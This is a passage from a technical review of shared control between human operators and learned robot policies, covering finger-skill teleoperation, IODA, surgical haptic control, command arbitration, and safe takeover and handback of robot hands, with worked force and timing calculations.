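In *DEXPORT*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the same make of robot hand but mount it on a virtual-reality controller, which the operator carries to the object. No robot arm is present during recording. The operator chooses which fingers to move and tightens or loosens them with a joystick. When the operator lets go of the joystick, the current target stays fixed, so the hand keeps its grip.

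One skill, which the operator starts with a button, does come from RL. Its policy learned in simulation to turn a screwdriver by repeatedly shifting the fingers around the handle. On the real hand, the policy controls 12 joints, 20 times a second, while the ring and little fingers stay still and the operator moves the wrist. Xie and colleagues do not describe what the fingers do when the operator ends the rotation, which matters because some of them may be off the handle then.

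In 30 minutes, an expert operator recorded 122 pick-and-place demonstrations with DexPort, 86 with a data glove and a remote robot, and 68 with DexPort's joystick skills and a remote robot. The simplified finger control was slower than the glove when both were used remotely, so DexPort's advantage over the glove came from the operator being next to the object.

Delegating the fingers helps more when operators often fail at the movement by remote control. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an operator steers two robot arms with an exoskeleton and triggers RL-trained finger skills with foot pedals. The finger policy rotated a ball or an apple in the hand in 80 of 90 trials. Operators who controlled the fingers directly succeeded in 31 of 90, and in only 3 of 30 with a ping-pong ball.

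A designer can also give the operator's last grip command a time limit. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the operator's and the policy's commands for the arm but treats the gripper separately. When the operator opens or closes the gripper on the real robot, the policy cannot change it for five seconds. This reduces accidental drops just after a grasp. But if the operator takes six seconds to carry a cup to the table, the policy could open the gripper before the cup gets there.

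### A person turns one joint while the policy moves the rest

The finger policies above were designed to work with an operator. Many other policies learned to control a whole arm alone, but a user may still want to control one of its joints. *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2023) gives the example of Sally, whose assistive robot has an RL policy for carrying cups. To water her flowers, she starts the policy with a full cup and turns the robot's wrist as the arm moves over the flower bed. If the policy learned in training to stop whenever it spills, the arm halts and all the water lands on one plant.

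The policy can surprise Sally for two reasons. Its training may have included few tilted cups, because its own actions rarely produce them, so its output for a tilted cup is close to arbitrary. Or it may have learned a sensible reaction to spills that Sally has never seen because she has watched only successful runs. Training the policy further could fix the first problem but not the second, since in that case the policy is already doing what its designers wanted.

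The proposed remedy, Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions (IODA), gives the policy a false account of where the robot is. The software keeps a record D of states from runs like those the user has watched. A detector checks whether the current state s resembles them. If it does not, the software looks for the nearest recorded state:

s′ = the state in D that minimises d(s, s′)

Here d measures the distance between states. The policy chooses its action as if the robot were in s′, and the software combines that action with the user's command for the remaining joint. When Sally's cup is tilted, the nearest recorded state would ideally have the cup upright at the same point on the path, so the arm would keep moving.

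The 2023 test simulated a point moving on a plane. An RL policy controlled the point's vertical motion and a simulated user controlled its horizontal motion. The user tried to visit places outside the area where the policy had learned to operate. One unmodified policy moved erratically there and reached both goals only half the time. Another, which had learned not to move vertically outside its area, left the user stuck. With IODA, the point reached every intermediate goal and then the final one.

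A year later the group tried the watering task on a real arm. In *Imagining In-distribution States* (Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, 2024), 18 people each turned the wrist of a seven-jointed arm while an RL policy carried a cup of beads past five containers. They had one minute to fill the containers evenly. With the unmodified policy, tilting the cup made the arm drift off its path. Five participants exploited this by waiting until the cup was almost at the far end, then tilting it so that the arm moved back past the containers as the beads fell. With IODA the arm stayed roughly on its path, and participants lost far fewer beads and reported fewer surprises.

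IODA achieves this by hiding the spill from the policy. That is right when the user wants to pour, but if the cup holds hot coffee and a person is sitting below it, hiding the spill removes a learned reaction that might have protected them. The software cannot use the joint angles to tell which case it is in.

Later work has tried other approaches. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) considers a robot arm that runs a policy trained from demonstrations and has been pushed off course by an obstacle-avoidance controller. Its method steers the policy back towards familiar states. This suits a robot that has just dodged someone, but it would resist a user who tilts the wrist on purpose. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that adds the user's new task to its library of skills. In a scene for which it had no skills, the user had to control the robot throughout the first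 attempt, but by the third interaction the success rate was 100%. The method of Zhou and colleagues, which does not learn from the user, succeeded about 67% of the time.

### A stop that reaches only the policy's joints

The watering study also included a partial stop in one condition, where the software halted the policy's joints whenever beads were spilling but left the participant in control of the wrist. The beads kept falling in one place until the participant turned the cup upright. Many people worked this out by trial and error.

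They still performed slightly worse than with IODA, and took longer. The evidence for the difference in performance is modest (p ≈ 0.02, with a Bayes factor just under 3). As in the wearable-hand study, the tests did not account for the same people trying every condition. Participants did find the partial stop more predictable than the unmodified policy.

Beads in the wrong container do no harm, but the result can be worse when the hand is holding something that cannot move. Suppose four robot fingers have closed around the handle of a locked drawer. A fault stops the finger policy and the fingers freeze. The operator has not noticed, and keeps moving the arm away at v = 0.1 m/s. The arm's controller pulls the hand towards the commanded position roughly like a spring. With an invented but plausible stiffness k of 1,000 newtons per metre, the pull on the handle after t seconds is:

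F = k × v × t = 100t newtons

The pull reaches 50 newtons after half a second and 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg load, after one second.

The finger motors may give way before that. Xie and colleagues limit each joint of one of their robot hands to 0.5 newton-metres of torque. If the handle sits 5 cm from the knuckles, each finger can resist about 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 newtons, so four fingers can resist about 40 newtons. The pull reaches that level after 0.4 seconds, about as long as a person takes to react. This estimate assumes that an outside force can turn the finger joints backwards. If the gears lock, the pull rises until the hand slips, something breaks or the arm reaches its own force limit.

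Making the arm softer slows the rise in force. At 200 newtons per metre, the pull takes two seconds to reach 40 newtons. But by then the commanded position is 20 cm ahead of the hand, compared with 4 cm for the stiffer arm. The stored energy, F²/2k, is 4 joules instead of 0.8, so the softer arm springs back further when the fingers let go.

A better measure is to limit how far the operator's command can move ahead of the hand. With a limit of 3 cm and the original stiffness, the spring never pulls with more than 30 newtons, however long the operator takes to notice. Stopping the arm together with the fingers would also prevent the force from building up, but the operator could not then pull the hand away from a flame or a person. In either case, a vibration or sound should alert the operator that the fingers have stopped responding.

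### Freezing, opening or holding gently

When the software freezes the fingers, the grip depends on which position it holds. A gripping finger pushes because its commanded position lies slightly inside the object. If the software keeps that command, the finger goes on squeezing. If it replaces the command with the measured position, the difference between the two disappears, the corrective torque falls to zero, and the object may slip out even though the hand still looks closed.

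Xie and colleagues saw the same effect in training. Policies that learned from measured finger positions gripped weakly and completed an average of 11% of attempts across three tasks, compared with 64% for policies that learned from the commands. A freeze should therefore keep the last command when the hand is carrying something, unless that command was the fault. If the policy was crushing a paper cup when it stopped, keeping the last command would continue to crush it.

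Opening the hand removes the load from a fixed handle and frees trapped fingers. It also drops whatever the hand is carrying, so it is a poor response when the hand is holding a pot of boiling water.

The hand can also keep holding but cap its force. For an object of mass m squeezed between two sides of the hand, with friction coefficient μ, each side must press with at least:

N = m × g / (2μ)

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, holding a half-kilogram bottle takes about 5 newtons of grip force on each side, and holding a two-kilogram pot takes about 20. A fixed cap of 10 newtons would hold the bottle but drop the pot. The software could instead set the cap slightly above the force the hand was using when the stop command arrived, with an upper limit to protect people and fragile objects.

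Tang and colleagues trained an RL skill that keeps an object firmly in the hand when something disturbs it. Such a skill could hold a slippery apple better than a fixed force. But the skill is another learned policy, and it might treat the operator's pull on a fixed handle as a disturbance and grip harder.

| Situation when the fingers stop | Safer response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hand carries a sturdy object through free space | Freeze at the last command | Opening would drop the object |
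| The hand grips a fixed handle and the arm is still moving | Open | Freezing lets the pull build up |
| A person's fingers are inside the grip | Open, quickly | Any continued force may injure them |
| The hand holds something fragile | Hold at limited force | The last command may have been too strong |
| The software does not know what the hand is holding | Hold at limited force | The object may stay in the hand, and a hard enough pull can still free it |

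One hand can also be in two of these situations at once. In a drawer task from Xie and colleagues, the robot's hand holds a piece of laundry while pulling the drawer open. Freezing every finger keeps the hand attached to the drawer, and opening every finger drops the laundry. The safer stop would open only the fingers on the handle. The operator can do this during recording because one of the skills moves only the index and middle fingers. The finished policy outputs only joint positions, with no label for the skill in use, so a stop routine would have to use force or touch readings to determine which fingers are pulling the drawer and which are holding the laundry.

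## A surgeon and a reinforcement-learning controller sharing one instrument

When a surgeon and a controller push on the same instrument, its motion depends on both at every moment, whereas each joint has a single source of commands when the operator moves the arm and a policy moves the fingers. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) studies this shared arrangement with policies trained by RL. In its simulated, abstract version of surgery, the tip of a robot arm follows a straight path, goes around a rigid obstacle and rejoins the path, without touching any tissue.

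### Two forces added together

Sixty times a second, the human side and the policy each issue a force with three components, and the software adds them:

f_total = u_human + u_policy

It limits each side's force to 0.04 newtons along each axis, about the weight of a four-gram object. The policy calculates its force from six numbers: the tip's sideways distance from the path, the three components of its velocity, its distance from the obstacle and its progress towards the goal. The operator's force is not among them, so if the operator holds the tip back, the policy's inputs show only that the tip has slowed down.

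RL needs far more practice attempts than a surgeon could supply, so the robot's policy trained with a stand-in for the human. In one condition, the stand-in was a second policy that started without demonstrations and learned alongside the first. In the other, it was a fixed formula that pulled the tip, like a damped spring, towards a point up to 4 cm further along the path. Zhang and colleagues then stopped training the robot's policy and replaced the stand-in with real operators.

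### What the reward covers

The reward depends mainly on the tip's distance from the obstacle. Beyond 15 mm, the policy earns reward for moving along the path and loses some for straying from it. Between 7.5 and 15 mm, it earns reward for sliding around the surface at a clearance of about 10 mm. Below 7.5 mm, it receives a penalty, which is larger if the tip touches the obstacle. Separate terms cover returning to the path, reaching the goal and the amount of force the surgeon and the controller each use.

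Two of the three training methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO, are standard RL algorithms for several agents. They maximise the sum of all these terms, so a policy can accept a brief scrape if the shortcut earns enough. The third, the epigraph method, keeps safety separate. For a tip d millimetres from the obstacle, its safety signal is:

h = −(d − 0.5) / 15, but never below −1

At 8 mm, h is −0.5. It reaches zero at half a millimetre and jumps to at least 0.5 if the tip comes any closer. During training, a neural network estimates roughly the highest value h will reach in the rest of the attempt. The method looks for the best performance that keeps this value at or below zero, so faster progress cannot make up for a collision. Because the estimate is learned, it is not guaranteed to be accurate.

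In simulation, the epigraph policies were more cautious but took a wider detour. After training with a sphere, they never touched a cube in a shifted position, whereas the rMAPPO policies overlapped it about 1% of the time.

None of these terms rewards the policy for yielding to the operator. The fixed stand-in for the operator always moves toward the goal, and the learned stand-in receives the same reward as the robot. Training therefore never covers the case where a surgeon wants to stop halfway, for example after noticing unexpected bleeding.

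### Sixty trials with two operators

Two people tested the frozen policies by moving a stylus attached to a small desktop arm. A virtual spring linked the stylus to the simulated tip, and the software calculated the operator's force from the gap between them. Each person made five attempts of up to 20 seconds with each of six policies.

| Training method and stand-in | Attempts completed | Average time | Time touching the obstacle | Time forces opposed each other |
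|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, fixed | 10 of 10 | 9 s | 1.9% | 59% |
| MADDPG, learned | 9 of 10 | 13 s | 0% | 90% |
| rMAPPO, fixed | 10 of 10 | 10 s | 2.1% | 69% |
| rMAPPO, learned | 7 of 10 | 15 s | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Epigraph, fixed | 10 of 10 | 9 s | 0% | 26% |
| Epigraph, learned | 10 of 10 | 11 s | 0% | 94% |

With every method, the policy that had trained with a learned partner was slower and opposed the operator's force more. In the worst case, about 86% of the combined force cancelled out. One plausible explanation is that two policies that learn together can end up pushing against each other, as long as their combined force moves the tip correctly. The simulated forces from MADDPG and rMAPPO often opposed each other. A real operator does not supply the push that the robot's policy was trained to counter.

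This is weak evidence about surgeons. The study had only two operators, the researchers had tuned the virtual spring to those same two people, and each condition used one copy of the policy. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. A collision did not end an attempt, so an attempt could count as a success even if the tip had hit the obstacle.

### Pushing against the policy

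The operator and the policy have equal force limits, so the operator can push the tip backwards only when the policy is using less than its full force. If the policy pushes forward with 0.025 newtons along one axis, the operator can push back with 0.04, leaving a net 0.015 newtons to drive the tip backwards. If the policy pushes with the full 0.04 newtons, the operator can only cancel that force, which stops the tip from accelerating but leaves the operator no force to pull it away from danger.

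Holding the stylus still does create some resistance, because the virtual spring anchors the tip to the operator's hand. The spring has a stiffness of 1.7 newtons per metre. If the policy pushed steadily with 0.02 newtons, the tip would come to rest where the two forces balance:

0.02 / 1.7 ≈ 0.012 m

That is 12 mm from where the operator is holding it, which is more than the policy's 10 mm clearance target. At 0.04 newtons the distance is about 24 mm. Beyond that gap, the operator's force is at its limit, and moving the stylus further doesn't increase it. In the tests, the typical distance between stylus and tip ranged from 17 to 80 mm, depending on the policy.

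Zhang and colleagues do not describe any force sent back to the stylus, so the operators may have noticed the policy's push only by watching the tip. They also do not describe a switch for turning the policy off. An attempt ended when the tip reached the goal or the time ran out. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a surgeon would need a way to end an attempt sooner.

### Guidance that the hand can overpower

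A safer arrangement applies the controller's force to the surgeon's hand and lets only the hand move the instrument. Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, described in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*. Its guidance follows a fixed formula and is not learned. The force pulling the hand towards the desired path grows by 80 newtons per metre of deviation, up to a maximum of 1.2 newtons at 15 mm. The operator can easily push harder than that, and the instrument then follows the hand.

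Twenty people used a simulated version to move a ring along a bent wire. With the guidance, they touched the wire 21 times on average, compared with 32 without it, and finished in 75 seconds instead of 96. A second version of the guidance, gentler near the wire and stiffer further out, produced smaller improvements that could be due to chance.

In this system, the operator can keep the instrument still by holding their hand still, but if they relax it, the guidance can move the hand and the instrument with it. If the device receives no new force command for half a second, a software timer sets the guidance force to zero. This protects the operator if the program freezes, but the operator can't use the timer to stop the guidance.

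Guidance can still be unpleasant to resist. Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, added a setting that makes the controller yield more readily to the operator's input. In tests with 12 people, a moderate setting greatly reduced the conflict between hand and controller, with no detectable loss of accuracy. They measured conflict as the energy the controller spends working against the hand's motion:

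E = ∫ max(0, −F · v) dt

F is the controller's force and v is the speed and direction of the hand. If the operator braces against the force and keeps the hand still, v is zero, so the measured conflict is also zero, and a controller that used this measure to detect resistance would miss it.

### Mixing commands and losing authority

Many systems mix the two parties' commands instead of their forces:

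u = (1 − α) u_human + α u_policy

Here α is the policy's share, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier lunar formula. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control with Multi-Source Uncertainty* (2020) sets α by multiplying the system's confidence about what the user wants by its confidence in its own ability. If both are 0.9, the policy's share is 0.81.

This makes sense when the policy is right. But the loss of authority that Oh and colleagues object to matters most when the system is confidently wrong, because the user then has the least control just when the robot most needs correcting. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) adds that the confidence estimates are noisy.

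The formula shows how hard it is to stop such a robot. For the mixed command to be zero, the operator must supply:

u_human = −α / (1 − α) × u_policy

To stop the robot at α = 0.5, the operator must give a command equal and opposite to the policy's. The opposing command must be four times the policy's at α = 0.8 and nine times at 0.9. Suppose the policy moves the hand at 0.1 m/s and the operator's joystick can command at most 0.2 m/s. Once α exceeds two thirds, the operator cannot stop the robot. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps α at 0.8 so that the human always keeps some control, but at that cap this operator would need twice the joystick's range to stop the robot.

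Even an equal share of control can be too little for the operator. In a simulated test by Zhou and colleagues, 14 people completed 44% of tasks when their commands and the policy's were weighted equally, no better than without the policy. This was probably because one task required them to keep moving against the policy's direction, and equal weighting let them cancel the policy's motion but not reverse it. The success rate was 65.5% when any input gave the operator full control.

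Partial disagreement between the policy and the operator can cause a collision. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the operator steers right, the average of the two commands leads straight into it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) made the general point that mixing two safe motions can produce an unsafe one.

### Giving the operator more control when they disagree

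One reply to the authority objection is to base the policy's share on agreement instead of confidence. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Agent Joint Learning for Efficient Robot Manipulation Skill Acquisition*, used a policy trained from demonstrations to help people control robot hands and grippers. Users can set the policy's share γ themselves or let the software calculate it:

γ = ½ (1 + cos θ)

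The angle θ lies between the person's last action and the action the robot actually carried out.

| Angle θ | cos θ | Policy's share γ | Who controls the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | The policy |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | Both |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | The operator |

The software combines the two commands by adding random noise to the operator's action, which the policy then removes in up to 50 steps. Removing the noise pulls the action towards what the policy learned from the demonstrations. At γ = 0 there are no steps, and the operator's action passes through unchanged. At γ = 0.5 there are 25 steps, and at γ = 1 there are 50, after which little of the operator's command remains.

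Ten people tried the system on three simulated tasks with a robot hand, and it helped in all of them. In the hardest, driving a nail with a hammer, the success rate rose from 42% to 67% in one group and from 34% to 56% in the other. When four people used a real gripper, the improvement was smaller, from 70% to 79%. None of these tests measured how quickly a person could stop the robot.

The rule partly answers the objection, because a policy cannot keep control merely by being confident. But it works poorly when the operator keeps pushing against the policy. Suppose γ is 1 and the operator reverses direction while the robot carries out the policy's action. Then θ is 180°, and the operator gets full control of the next step. In that step the robot does exactly what the operator commands, so θ is 0° and full control returns to the policy. Applied literally and without smoothing, the rule would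 alternate control between the two, and the robot would jerk back and forth instead of retreating.

This happens because the rule compares the operator's command with the executed action, which may already be the operator's own. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar rule that compares the operator's command with the policy's proposed action. Under this rule, an operator who pushes directly against the policy keeps more than 99% of the control for as long as the disagreement lasts. In simulation, people completed 75% of tasks with this rule, the best result of any method in that test. However, a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robots ranked full manual control first.

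Rules based on agreement can also be slow. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the time from the start of a correction until the robot's motion came within 20% of the operator's commanded direction and speed. The median was 0.15 seconds when the operator took over completely, 0.85 seconds with a rule based only on agreement, and 1.15 seconds with a fixed equal mix. With a rule that also used the policy's uncertainty and how hard the operator was pushing, the median was 0.20 seconds. The equal mix took one second longer than a full takeover, and a robot moving at 0.1 m/s travels 10 cm in that time.

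### An operator who holds still

Someone who is startled may freeze instead of pushing back. The operator's action is then zero and has no direction, so the angle θ does not exist. Calculating its cosine means dividing zero by zero:

cos θ = (u_human · u) / (|u_human| × |u|) = 0 / 0

Luo and colleagues give no rule for this case, so the result depends on how the programmer handles it. A common safeguard adds a tiny number to the denominator, which makes the cosine 0 and leaves the policy with a share of 0.5. Hands also tremble, and camera tracking adds small errors. If the software treats these movements as commands, γ jumps between 0 and 1 because their directions are close to random. The robot doesn't reliably stop in either case.

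Under Zhou and colleagues' explicit rule, the policy gets full control, rather than stopping, when the operator's input falls below a small threshold. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* likewise lets users hand control to the robot by giving no input.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people using shared control gave commands only 32% to 47% of the time, and most versions reduced their workload. If a still joystick meant "stop", they would have to keep moving it just to let the robot work. A held switch, like the one Honerkamp and colleagues use to keep their RL agent active, lets the operator leave the joystick alone without stopping the robot.

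### A separate stop

An operator can use shared control to correct or slow a robot, but cannot rely on it to stop the robot. If the system blends the operator's commands with the policy's, the policy's commands usually control the motion when the operator holds still, and an operator who pushes back may not have enough authority to halt it. If the system adds their forces together, a hand held still resists the policy but can be dragged along. Both kinds of system need a separate control that removes the policy's contribution regardless of what the operator's hand is doing.

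Grip strength is one possible override signal. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) describes force sensors on the handles of a system for steering tiny magnetic robots. Before each session, the operator holds the handle normally and then with a deliberate "override grip", and the software scales later readings between the two, from 0 to 1. An operator can squeeze without moving, so the signal works even when the hand is still. But a network in that system predicts how to divide authority, so a squeeze does not guarantee a stop. Cutting the policy's share to zero whenever grip strength passes a set threshold would be more dependable.

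Switching off the policy can stop the robot or make it move, depending on how the operator's and policy's inputs are combined. With mixed commands, setting α to zero while the joystick is centred brings the robot to rest. In the surgical simulation, an operator might be pulling back with the full 0.04 newtons when the policy's force disappears. The virtual spring would then pull the tip back towards the stylus, which would be at least 24 mm away if the tip had been at rest. Fading the policy's force out over a fraction of a second would soften this movement but slightly delay the stop. Alternatively, the system could lock the instrument in place first and release it only when the stylus and the tip are aligned again.

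Some machines should not lose their assistance while they are moving. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) describes an RL agent trained to add corrections to a pilot's commands for a simulated spacecraft and a drone. The agent learned to keep its corrections as small as possible while avoiding crashes, because it could otherwise have prevented collisions by cancelling every command the pilot gave. If a pilot who depends on those corrections switches them off in mid-air, the drone may crash, so a stop control would have to make it hover or land before shutting down the agent.

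## Taking over a robot hand that holds an object, and handing it back

When an operator takes over a robot hand that is holding an object, the object falls if the policy's grip ends before the operator's begins. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this handover in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, using HandITL, a system developed at ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Their policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. VLA models build on networks trained on large collections of images and text, which helps them connect a phrase such as "the electric drill" with what the camera shows. Li and colleagues adapted an existing model using 20 hours of demonstrations and no reinforcement learning.

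### Why the fingers jump

To control a robot hand remotely, an operator often wears gloves that measure the pose of their fingers, and software converts this pose into joint angles for the robot. This works well while the operator stays in control, but when the policy is in control, the operator's hand is usually resting in a different pose from the robot's.

Suppose a robot finger is bent at 60° around a drill handle, while the operator's relaxed finger corresponds to 10°. These figures are invented. If the operator takes over and the software sends its next command 20 milliseconds later, the finger has to move 50° in one cycle:

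(60° − 10°) / 0.02 s = 2,500° per second

A robot finger won't reach that speed, but its motor will push as hard as its limits allow, and the hand will spring open. Li and colleagues call this jump in the command a "gesture jump".

Slowing the change down would only delay the drill's fall slightly. If the software spread the change over two seconds, as Ai and colleagues do on their two-armed robot, the finger would move at 25° per second but still end up at 10°. The operator could copy the robot's grip before taking over, but would have to match about 20 joints by eye.

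With robot arms, designers can move the operator's device instead. Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection* describes a motorised leader arm that moves to match the robot's pose when the operator pauses the policy. Its motors go slack once the operator takes control. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) sends the policy's commands to the leader arms and the robot's arms at the same time. This keeps them aligned, so the operator can start correcting immediately. A sensing glove has no motors to move a person's fingers into position, so HandITL changes the mapping between the operator's hand and the robot's.

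### Transferring only the movement since takeover

The operator starts a takeover by pressing a foot pedal. The software records the pose of the operator's hand and the robot's hand at that moment, t₀, and from then on transfers only the change:

v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) ≈ v_operator(t) − v_operator(t₀)

Here v is the vector from the wrist to a fingertip, with the operator's vectors scaled to the size of the robot's hand. If the operator's fingers stay still, the right-hand side is zero and the robot keeps its grip. In the drill example, if the operator bent a finger from 10° to 15°, the robot's finger would bend from 60° to roughly 65° and tighten the grip.

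In each cycle, the software searches for the joint angles that best match this change, penalising large movements between cycles and poses in which parts of the hand would collide. It handles pinching separately, because a purely relative mapping could leave a gap between the robot's fingertips when the operator's are touching, which would make it hard to pick up a screw. When the operator's thumb and fingertip come close together, the software gradually brings the robot's together too, whatever their starting positions. As written, the formula would also do this if the operator was already pinching when they pressed the pedal, so an open, relaxed hand is the safer starting pose.

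The arm works differently. The software measures how far the operator's wrist has moved in the last 0.04 seconds, smooths the result, and adds a small displacement to the policy's target:

arm target = policy's target + gain × wrist velocity × time step

With a gain of 1, a wrist speed of 0.1 m/s and a time step of 20 milliseconds, the target shifts by 2 mm. When the wrist stops moving, the added term fades to zero, so the operator need not return their hand to a neutral position. But the arm's target then goes back to the policy's own target. A nudge towards a different cup has a lasting effect only if the operator keeps moving or the policy replans from the new position.

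HandITL has two modes, which Li and colleagues summarise on the project's web page as a weighted sum:

a_executed = α × a_policy + β × a_operator

The two weights are separate and need not add up to 1. In full takeover, the operator's command dominates, which suits a serious failure such as a badly placed grasp. In copilot mode, the policy remains the main controller and the operator adds small corrections. As in the other forms of shared control described earlier, an operator in copilot mode cannot stop the arm by holding still. Full takeover reliably stops the policy only if the policy's weight, α, falls to zero, and the operator's command can dominate while α is still above zero.

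### The drill and bread-clip trials

Li and colleagues tested the system on two Franka arms with seven joints each and two ByteDexter hands with 21 degrees of freedom each, 56 in all. They compared HandITL's mapping with three others. Direct switching copies the operator's absolute hand pose as soon as they take over. The Jacobian method converts each small fingertip movement into joint movements, using a matrix that relates the two. Delta mapping works out the joint angles that ordinary remote control would command, and adds their change since takeover to the robot's angles:

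q_robot(t) = q_robot(t₀) + q_remote(t) − q_remote(t₀)

In each trial, the operator first made the robot grasp a drill or a bread clip, then switched to the policy and took over three times while it ran. Each combination of tool and method had ten trials, for a total of 30 takeovers. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or loosen its finger on the drill's trigger. With HandITL, the grasp held nearly every time. The one failure with the bread clip came from something the operator did after a successful takeover.

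Li and colleagues measured the jump as the change in the hand's joint commands from one control step to the next. For the bread clip, the jump averaged 0.0438 with direct switching and 0.000068 with HandITL, a reduction of 99.8%. For the drill, the reduction was about 99%. If the unit is radians, the bread-clip jump with direct switching was about 2.5°, much smaller than in the invented example but still enough to disturb a grasp.

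According to its formula, delta mapping should not cause a jump, because the two remote-control terms cancel out at takeover. However, its measured jump for the bread clip was 0.00623, about 86% smaller than with direct switching but some 90 times larger than with HandITL. Small movements of the operator's hand between steps could explain the jump.

A second test measured how well people could perform tasks using each mapping. The operator was in control from the start, so this test did not include a takeover. Two operators made five attempts each at two tasks: picking up and placing small parts, and picking up a drill and pressing its trigger.

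| Method | Average time, parts | Grasp retries in ten trials, parts | Average time, drill | Trigger pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandITL | 42.8 s | 1 | 14.4 s | 8 of 10 |
| Direct remote control | 52.9 s | 8 | 15.5 s | 10 of 10 |
| Delta mapping | 56.7 s | 9 | 17.3 s | 8 of 10 |
| Jacobian method | 68.0 s | 14 | 19.4 s | 7 of 10 |

HandITL's headline results come from the parts task, where it reduced completion time by 19.1% and grasp failures by 87.5%, from eight to one, compared with direct remote control. Most of the time saving came from the second operator, whose average fell from 61.9 to 45.6 seconds. The first operator's average fell from 43.9 to 40.0 seconds. With the drill, direct remote control was slightly slower than HandITL but pressed the trigger every time. Li and colleagues explain that HandITL was less reliable because its finger mapping differs slightly from what the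 operators expect, and they had no sense of touch to help them adjust.

Delta mapping was slower than direct remote control because it copies joint movements without checking where the fingertips end up. Errors build up during fast movements, and the thumb may then miss the finger it should meet. The starting offset also remains, so in the earlier example the robot's finger is always bent 50° more than the operator's. When the operator opens their finger fully to 0°, the robot's finger is still at 50° and may not release the drill.

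HandITL's mapping reduces this problem but does not remove it. An operator who runs out of room can disengage, move their hand to a better pose and engage again, like someone lifting a computer mouse to reposition it. During a real takeover, the robot's hand should hold its last command while the operator does this. Otherwise the policy could move the fingers.

Li and colleagues built HandITL largely to collect training data, and takeover controls are also used for this in RL. One hour of corrections improved their policy more than one hour of new demonstrations did, by 19% on average across three long tasks, with ten test runs per policy. Corrections made in copilot mode generally helped most. Li and colleagues warn that correction data can contain "panic-induced noise", the hurried movements of someone trying to prevent an accident.

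### Returning control to the policy

HandITL measured jumps at takeover but not at handback. The drill and bread-clip trials offer some indirect evidence about handback, since the policy regained control between takeovers and nearly all the grasps held. But in those trials the robot mostly had to keep holding a tool, and handback is harder when the operator has moved the arm, the object or both.

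One danger is an outdated action chunk. If the queue still contains targets for a mug 20 cm from where the operator left the hand, and commands are sent 30 times a second, the hand would have to cover that distance in a thirtieth of a second, at 6 m/s, to reach the first old target. Ai and colleagues remove these targets by emptying the queue at takeover and again at release.

Software that smooths the join between chunks can also bring back the old plan. The method in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* keeps the unused part of the current chunk while it computes the next one, and Hugging Face's LeRobot can blend a new chunk with the previous one over a set number of steps. If a program empties the queue but keeps the old chunk for blending, the first new actions will still lean towards the old path. A policy that keeps earlier images in memory has a similar problem. In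 LeRobot's continuous recording mode, the queue and the policy's memory carry over from one recorded episode to the next, which makes sense when the robot keeps working but would be a mistake after a takeover.

A very small jump can also cause trouble if it loosens the grip. Suppose the operator commands a finger to 65°, but the drill handle stops it at 60°. If the policy's first command is 61°, the difference between the commanded and measured positions, which produces the squeeze, shrinks from 5° to 1°, and the squeeze falls by 80%. The finger barely moves, but the drill may slip out. The software should therefore compare the policy's first command with both the operator's last command and the measured position.

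### A changed scene and an unfamiliar state

Even a fresh plan can fail if the scene has changed. In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) tested ten learned policies in a simulator by making changes while the robot was moving, such as shifting a block, adding an obstacle, pushing the arm or disturbing the camera view. Across the eight main types of change, the average success rate on the current instruction fell from 69.9% to 63.0%. Pushing the arm, which was tested separately, reduced success by 5.6 percentage points in the runs where it took place.

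Outdated plans explain only part of this. When the program moved the target block, the robot turned towards the new position within a few steps in most runs, including those that failed. The robot passed through the block's old position in only 27 of the 150 failures. Discarding the queue can do harm when the scene is unchanged and only the camera view has become worse. For the X-VLA policy, discarding actions planned from the earlier, clear view reduced success by 4.7 points. Old actions should still be discarded after a takeover that has moved the arm, because they start from the wrong place, but they may still be useful after a short pause in which nothing moved.

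A policy that completes one instruction after a change can still fail on the next. In runs where the robot completed the current instruction both with and without the change, Pakdamansavoji found that it completed the next one 77.5% of the time after a change during the motion, compared with 85.5% without a change. An operator should therefore keep watching after the robot finishes its first step following handback.

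The operator may also leave the robot in a state that was not in the policy's training data. Policies often learn from successful demonstrations, which include few dropped objects or half-open grippers. *RoboRecover* (2026) started policies in the middle of disturbed runs and found that a high success rate from normal starting positions did not guarantee that a policy could fix the problem and continue. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a bowl but still moved its empty gripper to the plate.

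A policy can also misjudge how much of the task remains. In tests described in *PRTS* (2026), people waited until a robot had assembled three gears, then moved one back to its starting place. In one type of failure, the policy treated the task as finished and never returned to the missing step. An operator who undoes a step to correct it could cause the same failure.

### Making the robot safe, restoring the task and resuming it

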